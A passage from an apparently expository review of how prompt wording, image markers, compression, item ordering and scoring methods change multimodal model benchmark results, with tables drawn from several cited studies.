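| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 84.7 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6 | 76.5 | 81.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.5 | 63.5 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.3 | 77.6 | 71.8 |

InternVL3-8B overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger proprietary model, when the label text is larger, but this could easily be chance. All the scores are multiples of 1/85, so they appear to come from 85 questions. With the larger text, InternVL3-8B gained one correct answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost one.

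The drop with the square marker is much larger. InternVL3-8B lost 11 correct answers while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained six, which widened the gap between them from one question to 18. (The paper's introduction says the square marker raised InternVL3-8B's score, but the score fell.) The researchers searched for results that would favour or harm one model, so the table shows what selective reporting could achieve. A typical change of marker would probably have a smaller effect.

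A marker can also change the difficulty of a question if it covers part of the object. Feng and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders publish clean images with the coordinates of the marked points. Other evaluators could then draw their own markers and check whether a result depends on the marker style.

### Compression and resampling

Feng and colleagues discovered the effect of image compression by accident. They were getting different results from one another even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next token. They traced the differences to their machines, which used different low-level software for calculations or different levels of JPEG compression.

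They then tested four JPEG settings, the default and quality levels of 70, 80 and 90, which produce images that people can barely tell apart. On the BLINK depth task, the model ranking changed considerably, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro changed position. On MME, a conventional benchmark that depends more on knowledge, there was only one ranking reversal.

Feng and colleagues argue that small changes in the pixels matter more for marked points because these require finer visual detail. This is plausible, but benchmark size also contributes. They report that compression changes the rankings much less when the test has more questions. With about a hundred questions and several closely matched models, two or three different answers can change the order.

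Resampling also had a smaller effect on MME than on VPBench. The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from each VPBench task and from MME, and tested whether the sets gave the same ranking of the models. On VPBench, the ranking often changed between sets, and accuracy varied considerably more than on MME.

Sampling error explains part of that difference. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 questions, this is 5.0 points at 50% accuracy and 3.6 points at 85%. Feng and colleagues say that accuracy is typically between 30% and 60% on new perceptual tasks, compared with 80% to 90% on mature ones. Scores on MME would therefore vary less even if markers had no effect.

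### Matching changes to images and questions

*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared changes to the image with similar changes to the question, testing 22 open models from seven families on seven datasets. One was MMBench, and the other six show two images side by side and ask questions such as "Which animal has longer fur?", with "Left" and "Right" as the options.

Six of their 11 changes keep the correct answer, and the other five alter it. Consistency is the share of answers that stay the same in the first group and the share that differ in the second. The researchers rescaled consistency and accuracy so that 0 means random guessing and 1 means a perfect result. Average accuracy on the original questions was 0.49.

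| Change | Correct answer | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question rewritten as an instruction | same | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Question shortened | same | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Question made wordier | same | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Image blurred | same | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Image brightened | same | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Image rotated by 90° | same | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| "Not" added to the question | different | 0.35 | 0.39 |
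| "More" replaced by "less" | different | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Key word replaced by its opposite | different | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| The two images swapped | different | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| One image replaced so that the other wins | different | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Models coped better with changes that kept the correct answer, whether the researchers altered the question or the image. Only these changes, in the first six rows, measure prompt sensitivity in the sense that matters for a fair comparison, although Schmalfuss and colleagues count all 11 as tests of it. When one version of a question asks for the longer fur and the other asks for the shorter fur, the task has changed. A model that gives the same answer to both has misunderstood at least one of them.

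Those six rows still show a substantial effect. On a question with two options, a scaled consistency of 0.6 means that 20% of answers change. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because brightening can make it harder to tell which of two clouds is whiter, and rotation can alter the answer to a question about direction.

Average accuracy can hide instability when the two images are swapped. Their content stays the same, so the model only has to change its answer from "Left" to "Right" or vice versa. It failed to do so in about 27% of cases, yet average accuracy on these datasets rose slightly, from 0.48 to 0.53.

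The consistency of 0.00 in the last row understates the models' performance, because a model can answer correctly and still count as inconsistent. This happens when a model wrongly chooses the right-hand image, the researchers replace the left-hand one so that "Right" becomes correct, and the model says "Right" again. The scaled accuracy of 0.33 corresponds to about two thirds of answers being correct, so the models were not simply guessing.

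### The steadiest model family and its training data

InternVL2 was the most consistent model family. Its 40-billion-parameter model had an average consistency of 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the best model from any other family and 0.14 for Qwen-VL. Larger models within a family were usually more consistent, and InternVL2's one-billion-parameter model averaged 0.31. These averages include the changes that alter the correct answer, so they also partly measure how well a model understands negation.

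To investigate why the families differed, Schmalfuss and colleagues used a reliability score that combines accuracy with certainty:

reliability = (2 × accuracy − 1) × certainty

Certainty is 1 when the model treats only one option as plausible and 0 when it treats all of them as plausible. A model that is always certain scores 1 if it is always right and −1 if it is always wrong. This form of the score applies to questions with two options, before any correction for other levels of chance.

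InternVL2 models were more reliable than models of similar size from other families, so size alone could not explain their lead. Image resolution probably did not explain it either, because the lead remained when the researchers changed only the question. Across four families, reliability rose with the amount of training data: LLaVA-1.5 had 1.2 million examples, LLaVA-1.6 had 1.6 million, Cambrian had 9.5 million and InternVL2 probably had more than 50 million.

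Qwen-VL was much less reliable than Cambrian, even though its training set had 1.4 billion examples. Most of these were collected from the web with little cleaning. Schmalfuss and colleagues infer that diverse, carefully selected training data may make models less sensitive to the prompt.

The inference is tentative because the figure for InternVL2 is an estimate based on its predecessor, and how carefully its developers selected the data is unknown. The families also differ in architecture and training methods. Training the same model on different data and comparing the results would be a stronger test.

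### Five kinds of reordering

Evaluators can also change a prompt by reordering its material, even if every word and pixel stays the same. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested this in May 2026 on 18 models, including Gemini-Pro 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7, ChatGPT 5.5 and 12 open models. Their audit, FACET-PROBE, covers 12 datasets and more than 400,000 trials.

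For each item, the researchers drew six orders at random and recorded whether the answer changed. They compared answers by the option's content rather than by letter, so a flip means the model chose different content. The table gives flip rates in percent.

| What changes place | Average of 18 models | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36 | 11 | 13 | 9 |
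| Passages of evidence | 41 | 13 | 24 | 23 |
| Ranked documents | 26 | 8 | 11 | 26 |
| Images in a set | 24 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Mixed text and images | 50 | 25 | 26 | 24 |
| Mean of the five | 35 | 13 | 17 | 19 |

Gemini-Pro 3.1 was the steadiest model, with a mean of 13.4%. The paper calls this a share of trials, but it is a share of items, since an item counts once however many of its six answers differ. For answers y₁, …, y_K to one item in K orders, the any-flip rule is:

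flip = 1 if y₁, …, y_K include more than one distinct answer, otherwise 0

The flip rate is the average over all items. Testing more orders can raise it by revealing a new answer, but can't lower it, because any disagreement already found remains.

The flip rate can rise a lot as more orders are tested. Suppose that in each order, independently of the others, a model gives its usual answer with 95% probability and otherwise gives the same alternative answer. The expected flip rate is then about 10% with two orders, 26% with six and 71% with 24. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of orders, and rates from studies that used different numbers of orders aren't comparable.

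The number of different orders varies within FACET-PROBE. A set of two images has only two possible orders, so the researchers repeated them to reach six runs. Some flips are unrelated to order, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

The score can change by less than the flip rate, because one wrong answer may replace another and gains on some items can cancel losses on others. Across 26 combinations of Gemini model, dataset and type of reordering, mean accuracy was 62.9% with a single order, 58.0% with the worst order and 67.4% with the best.

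Only two of the five kinds of reordering in the table involve images. The figures for options, passages and documents come from text datasets, so they describe how multimodal models handle text. The rates for sets of images come largely from MedFrameQA, a medical benchmark. The researchers excluded 52 of the 70 items in the other dataset, Mantis-Eval, because phrases such as "the first image" would change meaning after reordering.

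The rates for mixed text and images are less certain because a language model acting as judge decided whether long answers were equivalent. On one dataset with short answers, the researchers also compared each response directly with the correct answer. The judge's flip rates were 4.8 to 11.1 points higher than those from the direct comparison.

### Why order affects the answer

A language model gives each token a position in the sequence and lets it draw only on the tokens before it. Each option in a list can therefore draw only on the options before it. If the question comes before the image, the model also processes the question without access to the image. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions*, tested three small open models and identified the assigned positions and the restriction to earlier tokens as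 the main causes of order sensitivity. Numerical precision had a smaller effect.

A simple preference for certain positions can't explain one of their examples. LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked which cartoon character appears on a clock. It switched from the correct answer, "Mickey Mouse", to "Bugs Bunny" when the researchers reordered only the three wrong options and kept "Mickey Mouse" second.

Option labels make answers more sensitive to the order of the options. Cheng and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B every possible order of the options for 191 V\*Bench questions, 107 with four options and 84 with two. When the model chose a letter, it picked the same content in every order for only 17% of questions. When the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the options' content instead, this rose to 61%, so labels account for much of the instability but not all of it.

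### Remedies for order sensitivity

Paruchuri and colleagues tried several remedies on Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Gemini-Flash 3 that don't require retraining. In "canonicalize-then-answer", the model first rewrites the evidence in a standard form and then uses that version to answer. The flip rates, in percent, show how little this carried over from one task to another:

| Dataset | What changes place | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | Gemini-Flash 3 |
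|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, medical text | Passages of evidence | 30 → 18 | 26 → 30 |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions in text | Answer options | 10 → 9 | – |
| CommonsenseQA, text | Answer options | 6 → 7 | – |
| MathVision, mathematics with images | Answer options | 29 → 29 | 35 → 35 |

The remedy worked for Gemini-Pro on medical text but not on visual mathematics, although the initial flip rates were almost the same. Paruchuri and colleagues conclude that prompt remedies don't transfer from text to visual reasoning, and suggest that the images may be why.

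The comparison can't settle that, because the two tests also differ in what they shuffle. The MedXpertQA test shuffles the evidence that the remedy rewrites, while the MathVision test shuffles the answer options. The remedy also made little difference when options were shuffled in text, though flip rates there were already low. It failed for Gemini-Flash even on MedXpertQA, so the one success may depend on the model as well as the task. Each test used only 50 or 100 items. Elsewhere in the study, Gemini-Pro's flip rate on MedXpertQA was about 20% without any remedy.

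Other changes to the prompt were no more dependable. A short warning about order raised the flip rate by an average of two percentage points across five models. Having the model reconcile several passes after rewriting the evidence raised Gemini-Pro's flip rate on MedXpertQA from 18% back to 29%. Allowing more reasoning lowered the rate on the same dataset from 41% with about 1,000 tokens to 28% with about 24,000, but made no difference on MMLU-Pro.

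Combining answers from several orders helped slightly. A majority vote over three orders raised mean accuracy from 62.9% to 64.8%, and a vote over six orders raised it to 64.0%. Asking twice and dropping the items with conflicting answers also gave 64.8%, but only on the 80% of items that remained.

Models' stated confidence is a poor guide to their stability. In a comparison of seven models on MedXpertQA, every model flipped its answers more often than its confidence implied, by 9 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 62 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini.

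Cheng and colleagues altered the models to give all options the same range of positions and to stop information from passing between them. This removed most of the effect of order but lowered average accuracy. To recover the lost accuracy, they trained each altered model to reproduce the original model's answer probabilities. Averaged over all orders and tasks, this gave accuracy 1.95 to 4.20 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. The method may be useful to developers, but it doesn't help evaluators compare existing models, because they would be testing altered versions.

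### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

FACET-PROBE suggests that they are. Paruchuri and colleagues report a rank correlation of about −0.95 between the models' ability and their mean flip rate, where −1 would mean that every stronger model was also steadier. They estimated ability with an item-response model, a method that test designers use to separate a candidate's skill from the difficulty of the questions:

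logit(p) = αᵢ(θₘ − βᵢ − δ − γ)

Here p is the probability that model m answers item i correctly in a given order, and logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)). The model's ability is θₘ, the item's difficulty is βᵢ, and αᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The shift due to the order is δ across a dataset and γ on a single item.

Paruchuri and colleagues estimated ability and flip rate from the same trials, which accounts for part of the correlation between the two. A model can't flip on an item it answers correctly in all six orders, so a model that gets 95% of items right in every order has a flip rate of at most 5%, even if order would affect it strongly on harder questions. Models from the same family are also not independent cases. The researchers present the correlation as a description of these 18 models, not a general law.

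The pattern is much weaker for the order of images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a flip rate of 21% and ChatGPT 5.4-mini 31%, while the open model Kimi-VL has 18%. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, has a lower flip rate than the two-billion-parameter version. A low flip rate isn't always a sign of skill, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Findings on answer formats are also mixed. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study with 48 formats, compared smaller and larger models on V\*Bench.

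| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7 | 81.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.9 | 81.5 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.3 | 36.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.8 | 47.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.2 | 61.4 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.6 | 71.8 | 4.2 |

The larger Qwen model is steadier than the smaller one, the larger Gemma model is less steady, and the two GPT-5.2 models are equally steady. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that size doesn't consistently reduce sensitivity. The Gemma result is weak evidence for this because the smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, scores so close to chance that a bad format can hardly lower its accuracy. Random guessing would give about 32% on V\*Bench, which mixes two-option and four-option questions, when each rotated copy is scored separately.

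Ismithdeen and colleagues found that proprietary models were more sensitive to prompts than open ones, the opposite of FACET-PROBE's conclusion. But their experiment didn't compare strong models with weak ones, because the proprietary models weren't always stronger. On MMStar with the baseline prompt, GPT-4o scored 53.5% and the open model InternVL2.5-38B scored 68.5%.

Their own results for the InternVL2.5 family agree with the idea that larger models vary less across prompts. Across the 59 prompts on MMStar, accuracy varied by 22.6 points for the 1B model, 12.0 for the 8B model and 10.1 for the 38B model.

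The two studies also changed different parts of the prompt. Ismithdeen and colleagues mostly varied the instruction, which matters most to models that follow instructions closely. The careless-student prompt, which sharply lowered GPT-4o's score on MMStar, lowered InternVL2.5-38B's by less than four points. Shuffling images or documents gives a model no new instruction to follow, so a stronger model can ignore the order and still do what the prompt asks. Better instruction-following could therefore make a model more sensitive to instructions, while greater ability makes it less sensitive to order.

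Ismithdeen and colleagues measure sensitivity by the standard deviation of a model's overall score, while FACET-PROBE counts changes on individual items. If a new prompt corrects ten wrong answers and makes ten right answers wrong, the overall score stays the same but twenty items change.

*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) shows, in a text-only experiment, that two measures of sensitivity to order can give very different results. When a Llama model reasoned before answering, its accuracy became much more even across answer positions, with the measure of unevenness falling from 5.56 to 0.81. But its flip rate, the share of questions on which it changed its answer, fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%.

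## Wording effects in safety classification, object location and ratings

Rewording a prompt can change which option letter a model chooses or, when the output is a probability, how confident the model appears. This matters for image filters that ask a model whether an image is unsafe and block it if the probability of the answer "unsafe" reaches a threshold.

In May 2026, Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested seven open models on two benchmarks. UnsafeBench has 2,037 test images. HoliSafe-Bench has 4,031 pairs of an image and a user's request, which the model has to judge together. The researchers wrote 15 prompts for the same decision. Five allow only a label, and the other ten allow a short explanation after it. All of them require the first token to be U for unsafe or S for safe, and the score depends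 only on that token:

p_U = exp(ℓ_U) / (exp(ℓ_U) + exp(ℓ_S))

Here ℓ_U and ℓ_S are the raw scores that the model gives the two letters before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose a filter blocks images at 0.5 or above. One image might then get the following hypothetical results from three of the label-only instructions, shortened here.

| Instruction | ℓ_U − ℓ_S | p_U | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
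| Decide whether the input is Unsafe (U) or Safe (S) | 1.39 | 0.80 | block |
| Classify the input as Unsafe or Safe | 0.41 | 0.60 | block |
| Start with U if the input is Unsafe, or S if it is Safe | −0.66 | 0.34 | allow |

The image and the meaning of the labels stay the same, but the image gets through with the third wording. The three scores have a standard deviation of 0.19. This is realistic, because in the experiment the standard deviation across the 15 prompts averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. About 87% of the variance was between prompts that allowed the same kind of output, so whether a prompt allowed the model to add an explanation accounts for little of it.

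One prompt, which begins "Binary safety decision required" and then asks for U or S in the usual way, did much worse than the rest. With it, Qwen3-VL-8B misclassified 58.7% of the UnsafeBench training images, compared with 30.8% for the median prompt. A randomly chosen unsafe image got a higher "unsafe" score than a randomly chosen safe one only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. Gemma-3-12B had the same problem with this prompt, although nothing in the wording reverses the labels.

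### Unstable scores and errors

Images whose scores vary more across prompts also produce more errors. Weng and colleagues sorted the images by the standard deviation of their scores and compared the steadiest tenth with the least steady tenth. For Qwen3-VL-8B on UnsafeBench, 17% of decisions were wrong in the steadiest tenth and 46% in the least steady. The error rate was higher in the least steady tenth for all 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

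Part of this relationship is arithmetic. With only two labels, if nine prompts produce "unsafe" and six produce "safe", at least six of the 15 decisions must be wrong. But steady scores can also be wrong, and Llama-3.2-11B got 40% of decisions wrong even on the steadiest tenth of HoliSafe-Bench. For choosing which images to leave to a human reviewer, the distance of the average score from 0.5 was usually a better guide to errors than the spread between prompts.

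### Averaging over prompts

One remedy is to query the model with several prompts and average the probabilities. The average for the image in the example would be 0.58, so the filter would block it.

The researchers scored the probabilities with negative log-likelihood, or log loss. For one image this is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Lower is better, and confident errors raise the loss sharply. For example, a model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. If the example image is unsafe, the three prompts have losses of 0.22, 0.51 and 1.08, which average 0.60. Averaging the probabilities first gives a loss of 0.54. This loss can never be higher than the prompts' average loss, but it can easily be higher than the best prompt's loss, as it is here.

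Over whole datasets, averaging did better than this guarantee. The 15-prompt average had a lower log loss than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 combinations, even though Weng and colleagues used the correct answers to choose that prompt. This is probably because single prompts were overconfident, and averaging softens extreme scores when the prompts disagree. A typical prompt's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points.

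Averaging did less to help the models tell unsafe images from safe ones. In a typical combination, the average ranked images better than only eight or nine of the 15 prompts did. With thresholds meant to flag no more than 5% of safe images, the average caught 29.7% of unsafe images on UnsafeBench, while a single prompt chosen for this purpose caught 30.7%.

On HoliSafe-Bench, averaging still improves greatly on a typical prompt, but it no longer beats a constant guess. The guess gives every input a probability of 0.403, the share of unsafe images in the UnsafeBench training data. These are log losses averaged over the seven models:

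| Method | UnsafeBench | HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Median single prompt | 1.319 | 1.753 |
| Average of 15 prompts | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| Constant guess of 0.403 | 0.666 | 0.685 |

Compared with a constant guess, averaging across prompts goes from a 6.2% improvement to an 8.5% loss. All seven models were worse at separating safe from unsafe inputs on HoliSafe-Bench. Averaging can smooth out disagreements between prompts, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. It is unclear why the models did worse on this benchmark, though having to judge an image and a request together may have contributed. The constant guess can't replace a filter because it treats every image the same.

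Averaging over fifteen prompts requires fifteen queries per image. Three prompts typically achieved 60% of the improvement in log loss that all fifteen achieved over a single prompt. An evaluator with labelled examples can instead choose one prompt and fit a formula that corrects its scores. With corrections fitted on UnsafeBench training data, the single prompt beat the average on UnsafeBench test images for all seven models, but the average did better on HoliSafe-Bench for six of the seven. Averaging is therefore most useful when there are no labelled examples or when the new images differ from the labelled ones.

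### Selecting an object

Averaging can backfire when the prompts describe different things. In April 2026, Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, tested a system with two components. An object detector called DETR draws boxes around the people in a photograph. CLIP then measures how well each box matches a phrase, and the system selects the box with the highest score:

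selected box = argmax_b s(b, p)

The score s(b, p) is the cosine similarity between CLIP's numerical representations of box b and phrase p. The researchers used 263 photographs with an average of seven boxes each, and six phrases: "a person", "a human", "a pedestrian", "people", "a woman" and "a boy with a hat".

The six phrases led to at least two different selections in over 55% of the photographs. This figure overstates the effect of wording, because some phrases, such as "a woman" and "a boy with a hat", should lead to different selections. Those two did so in 46% of photographs. The best evidence on rewording comes from "a person" and "a human", which led to different selections in 17%. Even these differences are not necessarily errors, since a photograph of seven people has seven correct answers to "a person". The system must pick exactly one, so a tiny difference in similarity can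 change the selection.

A hypothetical example shows how averaging the scores could make the selection worse:

| Box | "a woman" | "a boy with a hat" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Boy with a hat | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Blurred figure | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Each phrase alone selects the right person, but their average selects the blurred figure. Deka and colleagues show photographs in which averaging moved the selection from a clearly visible person to a less specific region. They didn't compare the selections with correct answers across the dataset, so it is unknown how often averaging makes the selection worse. Their result doesn't contradict the one on safety classification, because all 15 prompts there asked the same question.

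The system is also not a multimodal model in the sense used here, because neither DETR nor CLIP writes an answer. A generative model that locates objects writes coordinates token by token and doesn't have to choose from a fixed list of boxes. The 17% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often such a model would change its answer.

Generative models have the same kind of problem, however. In *BiGrounder*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to locate 564 buttons, menu items and other elements in screenshots. GPT-4o wrote three alternatives to the original instruction for each element, and the researchers checked that all were equivalent and unambiguous. Qwen3-VL-4B found 65.3% of the elements with the original instruction, 73.4% with at least one of the four versions and 56.0% with all four. Success therefore depended on the wording for 17.4% of the elements. Here, switching between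 right and wrong answers is a real inconsistency, because each instruction has a definite target. Training the model on its own rewordings reduced the figure to 14.8%, but the test covered only small models.

### Ratings with and without a rubric

In June 2026, Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026), in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, had models rate students' engagement from 0 to 3. A minimal prompt names the four levels, from "not engaged" to "highly engaged". A rubric prompt gives examples of behaviour for each level. A step-by-step prompt asks the model to describe the students' behaviour and posture before it gives a rating. These are the accuracies on 1,168 classroom photographs:

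| Model | Minimal | Rubric | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.1 | 67.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.5 | 64.9 | 33.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.4 | 49.2 | 33.9 |

GPT-4o trails Qwen2.5-VL by 11 points with the minimal prompt and leads by three with the rubric. (The text of the paper puts GPT-4o's drop from the rubric to the step-by-step prompt at 32 points, but the scores differ by 16.)

The dataset's labels come from a rule that gives each student 0 for using a phone or bowing the head, 1 for leaning over the table, 2 for reading or writing and 3 for raising a hand. The rubric prompt lists the same behaviours at the same levels, so it gives the model the labelling rule as well as rewording the question. With the minimal prompt, a sensible observer could call a room of absorbed readers "highly engaged" and be marked wrong. GPT-4o's 29-point gain is therefore mostly evidence that a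 definition helps, and little evidence of how sensitive the model is to neutral rewording.

Even the rubric doesn't fully match the labels, because it is based on the predominant behaviour, while each label is a rounded average over all students. If six students raise their hands and four use phones, the predominant behaviour scores 3. The average is (6 × 3 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 1.8, which rounds to a label of 2.

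Qwen2.5-VL's step-by-step score of 33.6% is exactly what a constant rating of 2 would earn. The model may have rated every classroom 2, or the scoring program may have filled in a 2 when it found no rating. The program did this in a second test, on 300 webcam images of individual students. GPT-4o refused about 98% of the step-by-step prompts in that test, apparently because they asked it to describe a real person. Counting every refusal as a 2 gave GPT-4o 36.0%, its highest accuracy on any of the three prompts.

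Accuracy on the webcam images is a poor measure of the models' judgement. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 5.3% with the minimal prompt to 39.0% with the step-by-step prompt, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was at most 0.10 for every model and prompt. The prompts mostly changed which rating a model tended to give.

### When rewording changes the task

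A useful check is whether a careful person would give the same answers to both prompts. "A person" and "a human" pass, while the minimal and rubric prompts fail. But prompts with the same correct answer can still differ in difficulty. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) changed an instruction to click a link named "1.25.0" into one to go to the admin configuration page. The target stayed the same, but the model now had to work out what the link does, and such changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) similarly varies instructions, from naming a screen element to describing its position relative to a landmark. A neutral rewording has to preserve both the correct answer and the information the model gets for finding it.

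For open-ended answers, the instruction also determines what counts as a good answer. A short caption may be excellent under an instruction to be brief but poor under an instruction to give detail. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), GPT-4o, acting as a judge, picked the better of two video captions 98.0% of the time when it saw the captioning instruction and 95.3% when it didn't.

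### Captions, documents and video

Evidence on longer answers is thin, especially for document reading and video description. The most extensive comparison is on image captions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, tested 24 models with four prompts. A separate language model then answered questions about each image from the caption alone, so a caption scored well if it contained the necessary information. These are scores on images of documents:

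| Captioning prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the image in detail | 90.8 | 83.1 |
| Write a very long and detailed caption | 90.0 | 85.1 |
| Describe the image under a list of topics | 72.4 | 83.2 |

GPT-5 leads with the first two prompts, which ask for nearly the same thing, but trails by 11 points with the list of topics. Although the test questions cover the same topics, Yang and colleagues found that models often treated the list as a form to fill in and wrote brief entries that left out details. Added guidance can therefore lower a score even when it points to the right information.

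Older captioning models appear less sensitive to wording. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) scored hallucination in three of them based on how similar objects are in meaning, using word embeddings. Average scores over 14 instructions were close to those from the original two, and the models ranked in largely the same order, though scores varied between individual instructions.

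*Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) compared a simple English prompt with longer English and Russian prompts that added context. Results for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini changed little, while the added English context sometimes increased errors. Other comparisons don't test wording. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) gives models one shared instruction where possible and uses the built-in prompt for models that don't accept another, so its results can't separate the model's effect from the prompt's.

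The clearest test of neutral rewording for video is *CountVideoBench* (2026), which uses three equivalent wordings to ask how many shapes of a given colour appear. Across these wordings, the share of exactly correct counts ranged from 10.1% to 19.0% for InternVL2.5-8B, from 18.7% to 26.8% for LLaVA-Video-7B and from 7.3% to 12.5% for NVILA-15B. These differences are large for such a simple question, but a count is much easier to compare than a description.

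Training on varied prompts, which Rosenthal and colleagues recommend for option formats, may have a drawback. *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (2026) examines models that find the moment in a video that matches a question. Two models trained on mixed prompts improved with one prompt but got worse elsewhere. On 600 new questions, they located the right moment 45% and 44% of the time, compared with 54% and 55% for two models trained on a single prompt.

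## Telling a changed answer from a scoring error or random variation

A model's recorded answer can change from one prompt to another even if the model would choose the same option each time. In the apples question from MMBench, the correct option is A, which stands for four apples. Three different causes could turn a right mark into a wrong one when the prompt changes:

| Cause | First prompt | Second prompt | Test |
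|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose another option | "A" | "B" | Read both responses and compare the options they choose |
| The scorer misread the response | "A" | "There are four apples", which the scorer marks wrong | Score the same saved responses with another method |
| The answer varies from run to run | "A" | "B", but the first prompt also produces "B" on some runs | Repeat each prompt unchanged |

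Several of these causes can contribute to a single change in score, so an evaluator may need all three tests.

### Three ways to score a response

Log-likelihood scoring doesn't need a written response. The evaluator gives the model the prompt and picks the option label that is most likely to come next:

recorded answer = argmax_i P(labelᵢ | prompt)

In pattern matching, a program searches the response for a label. An LLM judge is a language model that receives the question, the correct answer and the response, and marks the response correct or incorrect.

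These methods can disagree about a simple sentence. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C". If C is the correct option, the methods would typically produce these results:

| Method | Recorded answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the first token | A | wrong |
| Exact match with a label | none | invalid |
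| LLM judge | C | correct |

Log-likelihood scoring counts the article "A" as an option label. If A were the correct option, the model would get credit for an answer it didn't choose.

More flexible patterns can introduce their own errors. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists five patterns for extracting a letter. As printed, the first matches the word "answer", then a colon or space, then any letter, even one that begins a longer word. In "A possible answer could be C", it would match the "c" in "could" and record the correct answer only by accident. It would still record C if the sentence ended in "B". The study limits these errors by having GPT-4o mini read every response and using the pattern's result only as a fallback.

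Log-likelihood scoring returns an answer even when the model is about to write something else. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked how many readers out of 100 would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1, because it was about to answer the quoted question first. The five permitted answers had a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹², but rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 still produced an ordinary-looking forecast.

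Guo and colleagues propose checking option mass, the total probability of the permitted answers' first tokens before rescaling. It serves the same purpose for log-likelihood scoring as coverage does for written responses. They treat a median option mass below 0.5 as a warning, not as proof that the score is useless, because in another of their tests the rescaled probabilities still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

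### How much sensitivity disappears with a judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring methods create much of the prompt sensitivity found in earlier research. They tested seven models on text alone: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The other three are NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

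The researchers tested each benchmark with 12 prompt templates. For multiple choice, the templates varied the instruction, the labels and the requested answer format. The researchers compared conventional scoring with scoring by Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The conventional methods were log-likelihood for multiple choice, word overlap for NarrativeQA and, for MATH, a program that recognises equivalent expressions. For SimpleQA, they used only the judge.

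The largest change was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 with the judge, but 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. The intended range was probably 0.017.)

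Model rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the model rankings from each pair of templates, then averaged the results. Log-likelihood scores were available only for the four open models, so the fair comparison uses the judge's results for those four.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
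|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
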